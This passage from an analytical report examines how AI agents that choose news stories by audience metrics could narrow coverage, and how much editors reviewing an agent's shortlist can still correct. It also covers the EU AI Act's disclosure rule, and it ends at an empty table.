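Reporters resented the celebrity stories, but some saw them as a way to bring people from Facebook to the home page, where there were more serious stories. One reporter said that some of his decisions were "against the clicks," because people needed to know certain things even if most wouldn't read about them. The approach works only if visitors go on to a second story, which the newsroom could check with the same software that had led it to write about *Grey's Anatomy*.

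How managers use rankings also matters. Petre found that Gawker displayed the top stories across all its sites on a constantly updated screen called the Big Board. The New York Times restricted reporters' access to the figures, and those who saw them mostly used them to confirm decisions they had already made. Both used Chartbeat's dashboard, so the difference came from how each organization was run.

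Gawker's writers found the pressure for traffic stressful, but they generally didn't feel that it limited their editorial freedom. Some even found the numbers comforting after readers had abused them online. Writers who feel free may still choose stories partly for how they will rank on the Big Board. Petre also warns that the influence of rankings is hard to limit once managers display them in the newsroom, even if they are only one of several ways of judging staff.

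Professional norms are a third explanation. Mukerjee and colleagues cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who in *Metrics at Work* (2020) treats journalists' commitment to those norms as an important reason they resist metrics. They use her argument to explain Breitbart, whose founder saw news as a weapon in a cultural fight and rejected the standards of mainstream newsrooms. This is plausible, but they measured the outlets' political slant, not their norms. Breitbart may instead have depended more on Facebook.

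These explanations don't fit every case. Anderson (2011) had earlier found that The Star-Ledger used audience data far less than newsrooms in Philadelphia did, yet its home page showed the strongest effect in Zamith's study. The newspaper may have changed between the two studies. Its editors and readers may also have liked the same stories, as half of its prominent stories became popular at some point, one of the highest proportions in the sample. If shared preferences explain the effect, the 62 percent figure may have little to do with editors' use of audience data.

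### How small responses add up

Small weekly responses to audience numbers can change an outlet's coverage over a year, even if the change in any one week is too small to notice. Suppose a topic makes up 20 percent of an outlet's coverage and its stories get 10 percent more views than average. Each week, the newsroom raises the topic's share by some fraction of that 10 percent margin.

If the fraction is a tenth, the share grows by 1 percent of its current size every week, from 20 percent to 20.2 percent in the first week and to about 34 percent after 52 weeks (0.20 × 1.01⁵² ≈ 0.336). If the fraction is a fiftieth, the share grows by 0.2 percent of its current size every week and reaches about 22 percent in the same period.

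The calculation assumes that the outlet publishes the same total amount, so other coverage shrinks as the topic grows. In the faster case, other coverage falls from 80 percent to 66 percent. If it shrinks evenly, a council beat with five stories a week would drop to about four. The calculation also assumes that no editor notices and reduces the topic's share, and that the margin stays at 10 percent all year.

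The last assumption is the weakest. As the topic grows, it makes up more of the average it is compared with, so its margin over that average narrows even if readers like it as much as ever. Readers may also tire of it. The table shows the topic's share after a year under each assumption. In the last row, the margin shrinks steadily and disappears when the topic reaches 25 percent of coverage.

| What happens to the margin | Weekly response of a fiftieth | Weekly response of a tenth |
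|---|---|---|
| It stays at 10 percent | 22% | 34% |
| It narrows because the topic is part of the average | 22% | 32% |
| It also disappears as readers tire | 22% | 25% |

The assumptions hardly matter within a year with the slower response, but with the faster one the outcome depends mainly on whether readers lose interest. An editor would struggle to see the change in either case, because the topic never gains more than about a third of a percentage point in a week.

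The Facebook data suggest that human newsrooms are closer to the slow end, and that their responses tend to level off. Mukerjee and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of any rise in a topic's coverage carried over to the next day. If engagement with a topic doubled and stayed there, coverage would therefore settle about 0.06 standard deviations higher. This calculation from their published figures describes changes within a month. It can't rule out a slow drift of the kind in the table, which their method would mostly miss.

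An agent working from audience figures would probably respond more strongly than these newsrooms did. Every study in this section measured people, so this is an inference from the apparent reasons for their weak response. Busy editors don't always check the numbers, but an agent can check them before every choice. Reporters object when they have to write too much about *Grey's Anatomy*, and an agent wouldn't unless its instructions told it to. Human newsrooms also need staff to produce more of what is popular, whereas Moj Kraj's software already drafts about 100 stories a day.

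How often an outlet adjusts its coverage could matter as much as how strongly it responds to popularity. If the outlet in the example applied the response of a tenth every day instead of every week, the topic could reach a third of coverage in about eight weeks, before a quarterly review of the outlet's mix of stories. If readers never lost interest, the topic would take up about 95 percent of coverage within a year, though readers would get bored long before then and no publisher would let that happen.

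There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Because agents produce stories at low cost, they can add popular ones without dropping others. The council report may still exist, but it would compete with more stories for the same few places on the home page. An operator can also adjust how strongly an agent responds to audience data, or prevent any response by withholding the data, whereas an editor who has seen the figures can't easily forget them.

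## What drops out of coverage, and how the loss is measured

If software adds 50 crime stories a week to a local site and reporters still write five council reports a week, fewer visitors will see a council report. Whether the site has lost local government coverage depends on whether you count what it publishes, what it shows visitors or what they read.

The media scholar Philip Napoli distinguished between who produces the news, what they produce and what audiences encounter. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, note that much research on personalized news deals with the last of these. That made sense when software only sorted finished articles, but an agent that also decides which stories to write can reduce the range of stories available to readers.

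The mix of topics an app recommends can differ widely from the mix its users open. Park's *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyzed six months of logs from a mobile news app. The most common topic made up 37 percent of the articles the app recommended but 69 percent of the articles users opened. Someone who checked only the recommendations would have overestimated the variety of what users read. The recommender wasn't solely responsible for the difference, because users found most articles elsewhere in the app. Only 11 percent of the clicks that Park could check went to an article on that day's recommended list.

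### Public affairs and the "news gap"

News about government, policy and the economy makes up less of what readers click on than of what editors feature. Boczkowski (2010), in *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers*, describes how research assistants recorded the ten most prominent stories on each news site's home page and the ten that readers had viewed most, then counted how many on each list dealt with politics, business, economics or international affairs. On four American sites, the editors' lists had 13 to 17 percentage points more of this news. On 11 sites in Western Europe and Latin America, the gap averaged 19 points and ranged from 9 at Clarín in Argentina to 30 at The Guardian.

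Boczkowski worried that the editors' and readers' lists influenced each other, because prominent stories get more clicks and editors promote stories they expect people to like. For the American sites, he therefore removed stories that appeared on both lists, and the gap widened by an average of 19 points. But removing the same stories from both lists always widens a gap. Suppose public affairs accounts for six of the editors' ten stories and four of the readers' ten, a gap of 20 points. If the lists share five stories, two of them about public affairs, removing those five leaves the editors with four out of five and the readers with two. The gap is now 40 points, although the editors still have only two more public-affairs stories than the readers.

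By 2013 the research covered more than 50,000 stories on 20 leading sites in seven countries. *A Junk News Diet* (Boczkowski and Mitchelstein, 2013) reported that public affairs made up 55 percent of the stories journalists featured and 37 percent of those readers viewed most. At those rates, an agent that filled the top ten places with the most-viewed stories would include about two fewer public-affairs stories than journalists would. The eventual loss could be larger. Prominent display by editors presumably helped some public-affairs stories become most-viewed, and the agent would stop displaying them that way.

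Readers' appetite for politics also varies more than editors' output does. In the last three months of the 2008 and 2012 American presidential campaigns, both readers and editors chose more public affairs stories, but the share rose about 60 percent faster among readers, according to a column by Boczkowski that Northwestern University (2013) republished. The gap between them also narrowed during Argentina's political crisis of 2008, according to a London School of Economics book review (LSE, 2014). An optimizer might therefore give plenty of room to a presidential race and very little to a water contract in a quiet month.

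In *When digital audiences disregard the journalistic agenda*, Diez-Gracia and Sánchez-García (2025) reviewed 25 studies of the news gap, and all of them found one. Six found that it shrank during crises or political upheaval, and a few found that it disappeared or reversed. The agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers searched for the names that researchers give the gap, and someone who found no gap would have had less reason to use those names.

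"Public affairs" is also only a rough guide to what people need. In Boczkowski's scheme, a storm warning belongs with sport and celebrity news, although the warning may be the most useful item on the page.

### Benefits for people who never read the story

In *Democracy's Detectives*, the economist James Hamilton estimated how much investigative stories benefit society, including people who never read them. He valued the effects of several investigative series using standard cost-benefit figures, such as those for a life saved or a hospital visit avoided. He told the American Press Institute that a dollar spent on an investigative story can bring society more than $100 in benefits. Commbox's summary of the book describes one reporter who produced more than 150 investigations over four decades. The changes that followed included 31 state laws.

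These are cases in which reporting worked. Many investigations change nothing, so the average return is presumably lower.

Even a lower return could be well worth having. Suppose the story about the water contract costs $40,000 in reporters' time, and its 5,000 readers bring in $100 of advertising. The authority then reopens the bidding, and 60,000 households each save $30 a year. That is $1.8 million a year, or $45 for every dollar the outlet spent, and at least 55,000 of those households never opened the article. Suppose also that a story about a burst pipe takes a reporter two hours and gets 30,000 views. An agent that ranked the two by views would pick the pipe story, as would an outlet that compared only advertising revenue and reporting costs.

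Hamilton told ProMarket, an economics publication, that the market alone won't supply the best level of investigative reporting. Society gains from more reporting as long as another dollar spent on it brings somebody more than a dollar of benefit, but a publisher has reason to stop much earlier, when another dollar no longer brings in a dollar of revenue.

Software could help by making stories cheaper to find, as Hamilton's book suggests. An agent that reads every public agenda might cut the cost of the water investigation to $10,000. But the story would still bring in only $100, so the saving matters only if the person who sets the agent's rule cares about something besides revenue or views.

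### Small groups and common topics

A ranking by clicks reflects how many people want a story but not how much it matters to each of them. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, and 300 of them hold a residence permit whose rules are about to change. If 60 percent of those 300 open a story about the change and nobody else does, it gets 180 clicks. A crime story that 3 percent of all visitors open gets 300 and ranks higher.

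*Are Conversational AI Agents the Way Out?* (2026) describes sessions in which immigrant readers and journalists went through news stories that the readers had collected over a week. The immigrants often had to work out how a story would affect them, because most mainstream news is written for other people. The journalists wanted to cover what the public should know, and sometimes had to argue hard with their editors for a topic. Nobody argues for a topic this way when software ranks story proposals by predicted clicks.

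A personalized ranking could show the permit story to the 300 people it concerns and the crime story to everyone else. But the software would have to identify those 300 people, and the German home-page algorithm performed worst for newcomers and people with unusual tastes.

Personalization also shrinks the set of topics that everyone has seen. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, including an editor at a German public broadcaster who valued a "campfire" where people talk about the same news. The interviewees mostly described a worry, not an effect they had observed in their own audiences. In the German experiment, personalization only slightly narrowed the range of what readers clicked on.

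A single popularity ranking has the opposite effect, because it shows every reader the crime story and leaves out the permit story. Software that corrects one of these losses therefore tends to worsen the other, unless the outlet reserves some places for stories that all readers see, as the German site did with its first three.

When AI rewrites articles for different audiences, people may also learn different things from the same story. Yu and colleagues had language models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader. They had listed two to four pieces of information that readers needed to understand each article. The adapted versions never lost the main idea, but they kept only about 75 percent of the listed information. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that by about five percentage points. Because each list was so short, each omission has a large effect on the average.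 These omissions could still easily matter, and a researcher counting articles would miss them, recording that all the readers had seen the same story.

### Stories that nobody proposes

Stories that never reach an agent's list of candidates can't be counted the way the ones in Mr. Gates's box could. Yu and colleagues divide the path from source to article into four steps: sources exist, software can retrieve some of them, it presents some of those, and the journalist uses some of what it presents.

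A reporter in China described what her AI tool missed at the retrieval step. It couldn't find Arabic material about a foundation in the Middle East. It also couldn't read WeChat's Official Accounts, where many Chinese companies publish announcements that appear nowhere else. When she researched a subject she had covered before, it returned only her own earlier articles.

Yu and colleagues also asked three AI systems an open question that a publicly available German investigation had answered. Two systems failed to find the figures, and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers gave them the article's address. This is a single case, so it illustrates how a source can go missing but can't establish how often that happens.

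The journalists who described such failures mostly treated them as accuracy problems, and they reworded the prompt or did the research themselves. That works if the reporter knows something is missing. But if the agent can't read the water authority's agenda because it is a scanned document, the finished articles will contain no error that might lead anyone to look for the agenda.

A researcher can measure this loss only against a list that the newsroom didn't make. Suppose a public register lists 60 large contracts every year, and an outlet reported on 12 of them in the year before it adopted an agent and four in the year after. The eight lost stories appear in none of the outlet's logs. Courts, councils and inspectors keep similar lists, but no register covers the stories that start with a phone call from a worried employee.

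### Topic shares and the Herfindahl index

The simplest measure of coverage is each topic's share of the stories an outlet publishes or shows. To combine the shares into one number, researchers borrow the Herfindahl index, which competition regulators use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares, which is roughly the probability that two stories picked at random are on the same topic. With five topics, it runs from 0.2, when all have equal shares, to 1, when all stories are on one topic.

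The table shows a hypothetical local outlet's coverage before and after an agent starts choosing its stories. A third mix swaps the "after" shares of crime and local government.

| | Before | After | After, with crime and local government swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Local government | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Crime | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Sport | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Culture | 15% | 10% | 10% |
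| Herfindahl index | 0.215 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Politics and local government together | 50% | 25% | 60% |

The index before the change is 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.215. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally common topics that would produce the same index, and that number falls from 4.7 to 3.6 after the change.

The index is the same in the last two columns because a sum of squares doesn't depend on which topic each share belongs to. Yet one of these outlets has nearly abandoned local government and the other has made it the main subject. An editor would have to look at the shares as well as the index to find out which topics had lost coverage.

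The result also depends on how the researcher defines the categories. If politics and local government count as one topic, the index falls from 0.335 before the agent takes over to 0.295 afterward, so coverage seems to have become more varied. Other schemes leave out much of the news. *Climate Change in the European Political Debate* (2026) measured five topics in news outlets' coverage, from security at 13.1 percent of articles to climate change at 6.1 percent. The five shares add up to 52.4 percent, so at least 47 percent of the articles belong to none of them. Local news is in that remainder, so an outlet could stop covering the local council without changing the number of articles on any of the five topics.

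A topic's share of coverage can also fall when the number of stories about it stays the same. If the outlet in the table published 100 stories a month before the change and 400 afterward, then 20 percent and 5 percent both come to 20 local government stories. The loss is that readers have a harder time finding them.

Small samples make coverage look narrower than it is. Someone equally interested in five topics who opens five stories at random will score 0.36 on average rather than 0.20, because five clicks rarely land on five different topics. For the same reason, an agent's six-story roundup will tend to look narrower than an editor's 15 stories. Park corrected for this by randomly sampling as many of each user's recommendations as the user had opened articles. Among the 251 users with enough data, the index for clicks was still 0.082 higher than the index for recommendations, but most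 of the gap disappeared on another measure of variety.

### Sources in Apple News and in AI answers

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to describe where stories come from. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared editors with software inside Apple News. Apple's editors picked five Top Stories from the 100 to 200 that publishers pitched each day, and an algorithm chose up to six Trending Stories. For 62 days in the spring of 2019, Bandy and Diakopoulos recorded both lists with a program that operated a simulated iPhone.

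The algorithm's list included more stories than the editors' list (3,144 against 1,268) but drew on slightly fewer sources (83 against 87). Its three most common sources supplied 45.2 percent of its stories, compared with 23.7 percent for the editors' top three. The algorithm's list scored 0.689 and the editors' list 0.780 on a scale where 1 means every source appears equally often.

The subjects also differed. Distinctive phrases in the editors' list included "affordable care act" and "brexit deal," while those in the algorithm's list included names such as Kim Kardashian and Justin Bieber. The counts are small, as "affordable care act" appeared only seven times. Bandy and Diakopoulos couldn't see what readers opened or how the algorithm worked, so "trending" may not have meant most clicked. They did find that nearly all users saw the same Trending list, which gave people topics in common,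 though many of them were celebrities.

The editors' list was not a neutral sample of the news either. In an earlier study that Bandy and Diakopoulos cite, six publishers supplied 75 percent of 1,031 articles in the British edition's Top Stories. The app now matters much more in Britain, where Enders Analysis' *Apple News* (2026) puts its audience at about 14 million people a month. AppleWorld.Today (2026), citing other Enders findings, reports that The Times and The Daily Telegraph appear more often in Top Stories. National newspapers make up 5 percent of the app's titles but account for 55 percent of the time people spend in it.

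In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) compared news outlets' web traffic with how often five AI question-answering systems cited them. In the typical country, citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the system. Some of that extra concentration is probably unavoidable, because an answer cites only a few sources.

The systems also favored the same outlets. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.65, but Carragher calculated that their resemblance to traffic would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.26. If newsroom agents find material through these systems, many outlets in a country could work from the same few publications. Carragher didn't study newsrooms, so this is a guess.

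A high concentration index doesn't prove harm. British news traffic is more concentrated by owner than Turkish traffic (0.188 against 0.136), although Carragher identified 215 owners in Britain and only 26 in Türkiye. The BBC attracts 40 percent of British traffic, and many people would consider a widely used public broadcaster a benefit.

*Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) traces concentration to another possible cause, memorization in a model trained to produce the next headline for a reader. The paper warns that such a model could narrow what a large site shows if the operator adds no controls for diversity.

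### Readers whom editors overlook

Editors' choices are not a reliable guide to what the public needs, so an agent's departure from them is not always a loss. Bay City News's editors favored crime stories more than the agent did, and the journalists Gans studied misjudged who their audience was. The "campfire" editor told Yu and colleagues that reporters fall into the habit of calling the same experts, which AI-assisted research can sometimes break.

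The media scholar Matthew Hindman, whose argument Zamith summarizes, believes journalists now have a duty to use audience data. He wants them to combine it with their own judgment so that civically valuable stories reach more people. That is a good argument for consulting the data, but not for letting an optimizer act on the data alone.

Engagement figures can misrepresent an audience just as editors can. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) cites figures from the Austrian news site derstandard.at, where women made up 45 percent of readers but only 20 percent of active commenters. Male readers were therefore more than three times as likely as female readers to be active commenters. An agent that ranked stories by comments would mostly follow men's reactions.

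People who avoid the news leave even less data. The Reuters Institute's *Five things news media can do to respond to consistent news avoidance* names younger people, women and the less privileged as most likely to avoid it. It advises publishers to learn about these people's routines and priorities instead of what they click on. In another Reuters Institute study, people expressed substantial civic interest even though some avoided traditional political news. A most-read list would not reveal that interest.

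Search data can reveal demand that a site's own logs miss. *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand* (Soufan, 2026) compared English-language news about Lebanon during the conflict of March 2026 with Google searches from inside the country. Soufan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort headlines into four categories, and 94.9 percent of the 1,894 that fit a category were about the conflict. Among searches on four matching topics, the conflict drew 36.9 percent of the interest, and the currency, rent and passports drew the rest.

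The size of that gap depends heavily on the study's design. Lebanese outlets supplied only 6.9 percent of the articles, and the country's Arabic-language media may have covered daily life much more. A headline about an air strike that drove people from their homes counted as conflict, not living conditions. Each search category also used only one topic, such as "Lira" for the economy, so a different choice of topics would have produced different shares.

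Even so, people in Lebanon were clearly looking for information that this coverage rarely offered. Only seven of the 1,894 headlines were about the economy, so an agent learning from clicks on those articles would have had almost no evidence of whether readers wanted more economic news.

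## What an editor at the end of the process can still change

An editor who reads an agent's stories just before publication can correct a wrong figure, an unfair sentence or a misleading headline. She usually can't restore a story the agent left out, because she has no sign that it exists. How much she can change depends on how many candidate stories the software shows her and what it lets her do with them. Aspen Digital reported in April 2026 that the industry had no standard for overseeing agents and that each newsroom was deciding for itself what counted as oversight.

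### Four kinds of final edit

Suppose an agent proposes six of 30 finished stories for the home page. The table lists four ways to set up the final edit, and each row gives the editor one more power than the row above it.

| What the editor can do | Faults she can repair | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject each of the six | A false, unfair or trivial story, by stopping it | Weak framing in the stories she approves, and everything off the list |
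| Rewrite the six | Errors, tone, headlines, and the order of facts and stories | Everything off the list |
| Replace a rejected story with the agent's next choice | A weak story, if the next one is better | Important stories far down the ranking |
| See and choose from all 30 | The selection itself | Stories that nobody reported |

An editor who can only approve or reject a draft can't change its emphasis. If the draft about the water contract leads with household bills and doesn't mention its main point, the missing rival bids, until the ninth paragraph, the editor can publish it that way or publish nothing about the contract.

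An editor who can rewrite can move the bids to the top if the agent found out about them. If the agent worked from the water authority's press release, the draft won't mention the bids, and even a careful reading won't show that anything is missing. To find the bids, she would have to read the authority's agenda or phone someone, and that reporting takes much longer than editing.

Editors in a hurry also do little rewriting. The Wisconsin wire editors Gieber studied in the 1950s mostly edited for length, and most admitted that they "butchered" copy by removing paragraphs from the bottom. Shortening the water story that way would remove the bids.

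### Thirty stories and six places

Suppose the agent ranks the 30 stories by predicted clicks and shows the editor the top six. The three most important stories of the day are the water contract (9th), the council budget (14th) and a change to the rules on residence permits (22nd). The editor rejects two of the six as trivial. The software replaces them with the 7th and 8th stories, and she approves a page that includes none of the three important ones.

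The editor has rejected a third of the agent's initial proposals. A manager who measured oversight by counting rejections would think it was working well.

The editor would have to reject three stories to reach the water contract, eight to reach the budget, and 16 to reach the permit story. Some of those 16 would be good, and she would have no reason to reject them unless she already suspected that a better story was further down.

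The example describes an ordinary day. If predicted clicks had nothing to do with importance, the three stories would fall at random among the 30 places, and all three would miss the top six about half the time and the top eight 38 percent of the time. Public-affairs news makes up a smaller share of what readers click on than of what editors feature, so a ranking by clicks would probably miss all three more often than a random one.

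If the editor can see all 30 stories, she can take the three important ones and drop any three of the agent's six. The publisher loses some predicted clicks, and she spends more time. Suppose each story has 600 words and she reads 240 words a minute. Reading the agent's six takes her 15 minutes, and reading all 30 would take 75. But she could read only the headline and first paragraph of the other 24, which at 20 seconds each would add eight minutes. With 100 drafts a day, about what Moj Kraj produces, skimming the other 94 would add about half an hour.

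To an editor who is skimming, a water story that opens with household bills will look like routine consumer advice. She would do better with a neutral one-line summary of each story than with a headline written to attract readers. She would also need the list sorted by something other than predicted clicks, or the permit story would still be near the bottom, where she would reach it as her attention was flagging.

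An editor who sees all 30 stories instead of six gains control as well as information. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the system produces no result, from one who acts as a switch and can step in to change what the system would otherwise do. The editor is a gate for the six stories on the shortlist. She is neither a gate nor a switch for the other 24, because the software leaves them out without her approval and she cannot restore them. Showing her the full list makes her at least a switch for those stories.

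### When a shortlist helps

A shortlist can also improve an editor's choices. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) point out in *Shortlisting* that there has been little theoretical work on how to draw one up. However, *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyzes a model in which software shows a person some items from a longer list and the person picks one. Both estimate the same true order, and both make mistakes. If they are equally accurate, the software shows exactly two items, and its order doesn't influence the person, then together they pick the best item more often than either would alone.

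The gain from an editor's final choice can be small. Suppose the editor and the software, each working alone, would pick the best of three stories 57 percent of the time. In this model, an editor choosing between the software's top two would pick it about 60 percent of the time. She can choose the best story when the software has ranked it second, and the software removes some stories she would have wrongly preferred.

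This works only because the software ranks stories by what the editor values. An agent that ranks by predicted clicks does not estimate importance as the editor judges it, so it has no particular tendency to put the story she would judge best first or second. If the agent in the example ranked by importance about as well as she does, the three stories would seldom all fall outside the top eight, and a shortlist of six would be a reasonable way to save her time.

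An editor who sees every candidate story is still influenced by the agent if the agent also decided which stories to write. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two sets of 98 wire stories, each shown as an opening paragraph on a card, and asked them to pick 21 from each set. One set had 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other copied the uneven mix that a wire service had supplied to Mr. Gates. The two sets were roughly matched for newsworthiness using a panel's ratings.

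With 14 political stories in the set, politics made up 9.7 percent of the editors' picks, or two stories. With 21, it made up 21.7 percent, or between four and five stories. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms had "uncritically accepted" the wire's proportions. That conclusion is too strong, because international news made up 24.5 percent of the uneven set and only 13.4 percent of the picks. But if an agent picks crime stories for 12 of the 30 candidates because crime gets clicks, an editor who can see all 30 will probably still run more crime than she would from a balanced list.

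Gieber's editors could choose from everything on the wire, but they still relied on the Associated Press's budget, its list of the day's main stories, because they had to scan copy quickly and accept or reject it immediately. That list at least reflected what the Associated Press thought was important.

### What editors can correct

The best argument for a final edit is that editors know things the agent doesn't. If a minister resigned ten minutes ago, a ranking based on last week's clicks can't reflect it. In the German home-page trial, the editors got more clicks than the algorithm on days when demand for some topic was unusually high. An editor who knows that the water authority met last night can ask where the story is, even if it isn't on the shortlist. But she can use this knowledge only if the software lets her search the candidate stories or add one of her own.

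At Bay City News, the editor who complained about the missing Sausalito election story could name it because the newsroom's own reporters had written it and he could look it up. If he had seen only the agent's six stories, he couldn't have known which local story to ask for.

Editors also catch faults that no ranking would reveal. One of the agent's scripts read "Youth and veteran homelessness, thankfully, saw declines." The facts were right, but the newsroom wanted no commentary, and an editor reading the script could easily delete "thankfully."

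An editor can also change what the agent proposes in future. If it omits council votes three weeks in a row, she can change its instructions so that it always proposes them. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous involvement, because it comes too late to affect stories already published. It is potentially the most powerful thing an editor at the end of the process can do, because a single new instruction applies to every later shortlist.

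An editor's instructions don't always last, though. The synthetic voice in the Bay City News podcast often lost corrections made in earlier episodes, and it once read a vote of 30 to 8 as "thirty-eight." This was a speech tool, not the agent that chose the stories, and its errors are easy to hear. If a selection agent went back to leaving out council votes, its list would still look normal, so an editor could miss the error.

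The editor also has to notice a pattern in the agent's coverage before she can correct it. Readers and sources will soon tell her about wrong figures but seldom about missing stories. Her instructions are therefore likely to improve accuracy and tone much faster than the choice of stories, unless somebody regularly checks what the agent left out.

Baum and Laux suggest that when the person who approves each item can't also judge the system from a distance, an organization can have someone else review the system's results as a whole. In a newsroom, a colleague who doesn't work on the daily page could review a month of shortlists at once.

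### Responsibility without control

The opposing view is that the final edit mostly makes the agent's choices look like an editor's. The name for this worry comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest person takes the blame for something they had little control over.

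One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but designers had decided what the instruments would show, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

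An editor with a shortlist of six is in a similar position because her screen doesn't show the stories ranked 9th, 14th and 22nd. If prosecutors later charge the head of the water authority and readers ask why the site never reported the missing bids, the editor who approved that morning's page is the obvious person to blame. The people who decided to rank by clicks and show her only six stories aren't named on the page, but they had more to do with the omission.

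Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to act within minutes while alarms went off, an editor can hold a page for half an hour, ask for the full list or complain to the publisher. She therefore bears more responsibility than they did for accepting a bad arrangement. Omissions also rarely cause a scandal or get anyone blamed, because usually no one finds out about the missing story. The editor's approval then only makes the selection look like the result of human judgment.

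An editor can be blamed for errors in published stories that she had little time to catch. If a publisher gives her 40 drafts to approve in an hour, she has 90 seconds for each. If one of them contains an invented quotation, the publisher can truthfully say that she approved it.

Having little influence over the outcome may change how an editor works. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which proposes a way to calculate a person's real share in what a system does, warns that people who contribute little may lose motivation or interfere unnecessarily to feel involved. It also warns of unjustified legal liability and self-blame. An editor who can't change the selection of stories might spend her shift polishing headlines, and her heavily marked-up drafts would look like thorough oversight.

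Evidence from outside journalism also suggests that an approval step is a weak safeguard by itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 documented incidents involving deployed agents and finds failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. The organization's setup of the agent, as well as the underlying model, affected what people could know, see, stop and undo. The paper covers only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so it can't show how often approval steps work.

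The arguments for and against the final edit are largely about different faults. Editors correct the stories they are given, but they mostly approve the selection of stories unless the software shows them what else was available and the publisher gives them time to review the alternatives.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law now gives publishers a reason to keep a final edit. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to disclose that they used AI to generate or alter text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

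According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), these obligations have applied since August 2, 2026. Makers of AI systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for noncompliance at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

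The European Commission's guidelines (2026), published on July 20, define matters of public interest broadly, including politics, public services, health and consumer safety. One example is a newspaper website's AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision. A story about the water contract would qualify.

The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, and the review must include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor, has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text and uses it in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" don't count. An editor with 90 seconds for each draft would probably not meet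 this standard.

Redazione Zero can't use the exception because it publishes without human review, even though its publisher takes responsibility for the site. The company that owns a newspaper can hold editorial responsibility, so the law doesn't force individual editors into the position Elish describes. But the Commission expects publishers to make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

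The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. It should still cover a test that picks between two headlines the editor has approved, because the AI isn't writing anything new. A system like Baidu's, which writes new headlines for finished articles, would probably require a label in Europe unless someone reviewed those headlines too.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, promise to have suitable policies for review before publication (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards.

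Article 50(4) has little effect on how stories are selected. If an agent ranks 30 stories by predicted clicks and reporters wrote all of them, there is no AI-written text to label. If AI wrote them, the publisher can avoid the label by having an editor properly check the six it publishes. If the publisher adds a label, readers learn that AI wrote the story but not that software chose it for its likely clicks.

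In its guidelines, the Commission wants "editorial responsibility" in the AI Act read in line with EU media law. The European Media Freedom Act defines it as "effective control" over the selection and organization of what a media company publishes. A critic could argue that nobody has effective control over selection when the editor sees only six of 30 stories. But the publisher could answer that it chose the agent and the ranking rule. The Commission also describes editorial responsibility under the AI Act as a distinct concept.

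The rule may even draw editors' attention away from selection. Suppose checking the facts in one AI-written story takes ten minutes. An editor with an hour for the page will spend all of it on the agent's six stories, which is enough to avoid the label. Skimming the other 24 candidates would take her eight more minutes, and Article 50(4) gives the publisher no reason to pay for that time.

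## What editors do when shown audience figures or a machine's choice

Editors who can see every candidate story may still give the best places to those with the best audience figures. In two experiments, such figures influenced which stories journalists kept on a home page and how high they placed them. The effects were small, and a story's subject mattered at least as much. No published experiment seems to have tested editors who review an AI agent's selection of stories. The closest evidence comes from doctors, recruiters and online workers, who often accepted bad suggestions when checking a machine's work.

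### Taking stories down

In the fall of 2023, Riemann and Ehrlich asked 412 journalists and editorial staff, most of them at German companies, to imagine a Monday morning meeting at a fictional news site (*Up or Out?*, 2025). Each participant saw a home page with six articles, one highlighted in red, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with removing that article or urging colleagues to remove it.

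The highlighted article was a political, cultural or service article, the last meaning practical advice for consumers. It also carried a green, yellow or red light for above-average, average or below-average audience performance, or no light. Each participant saw one of the 12 combinations. To keep the articles comparable, all three were about coffee. The political one was about a café named after Vladimir Putin, the cultural one about the decline of Italian espresso bars, and the service one about the convenience of coffee capsules. The table gives the average willingness to remove each.

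| Topic | No figures | Below average | Average | Above average | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
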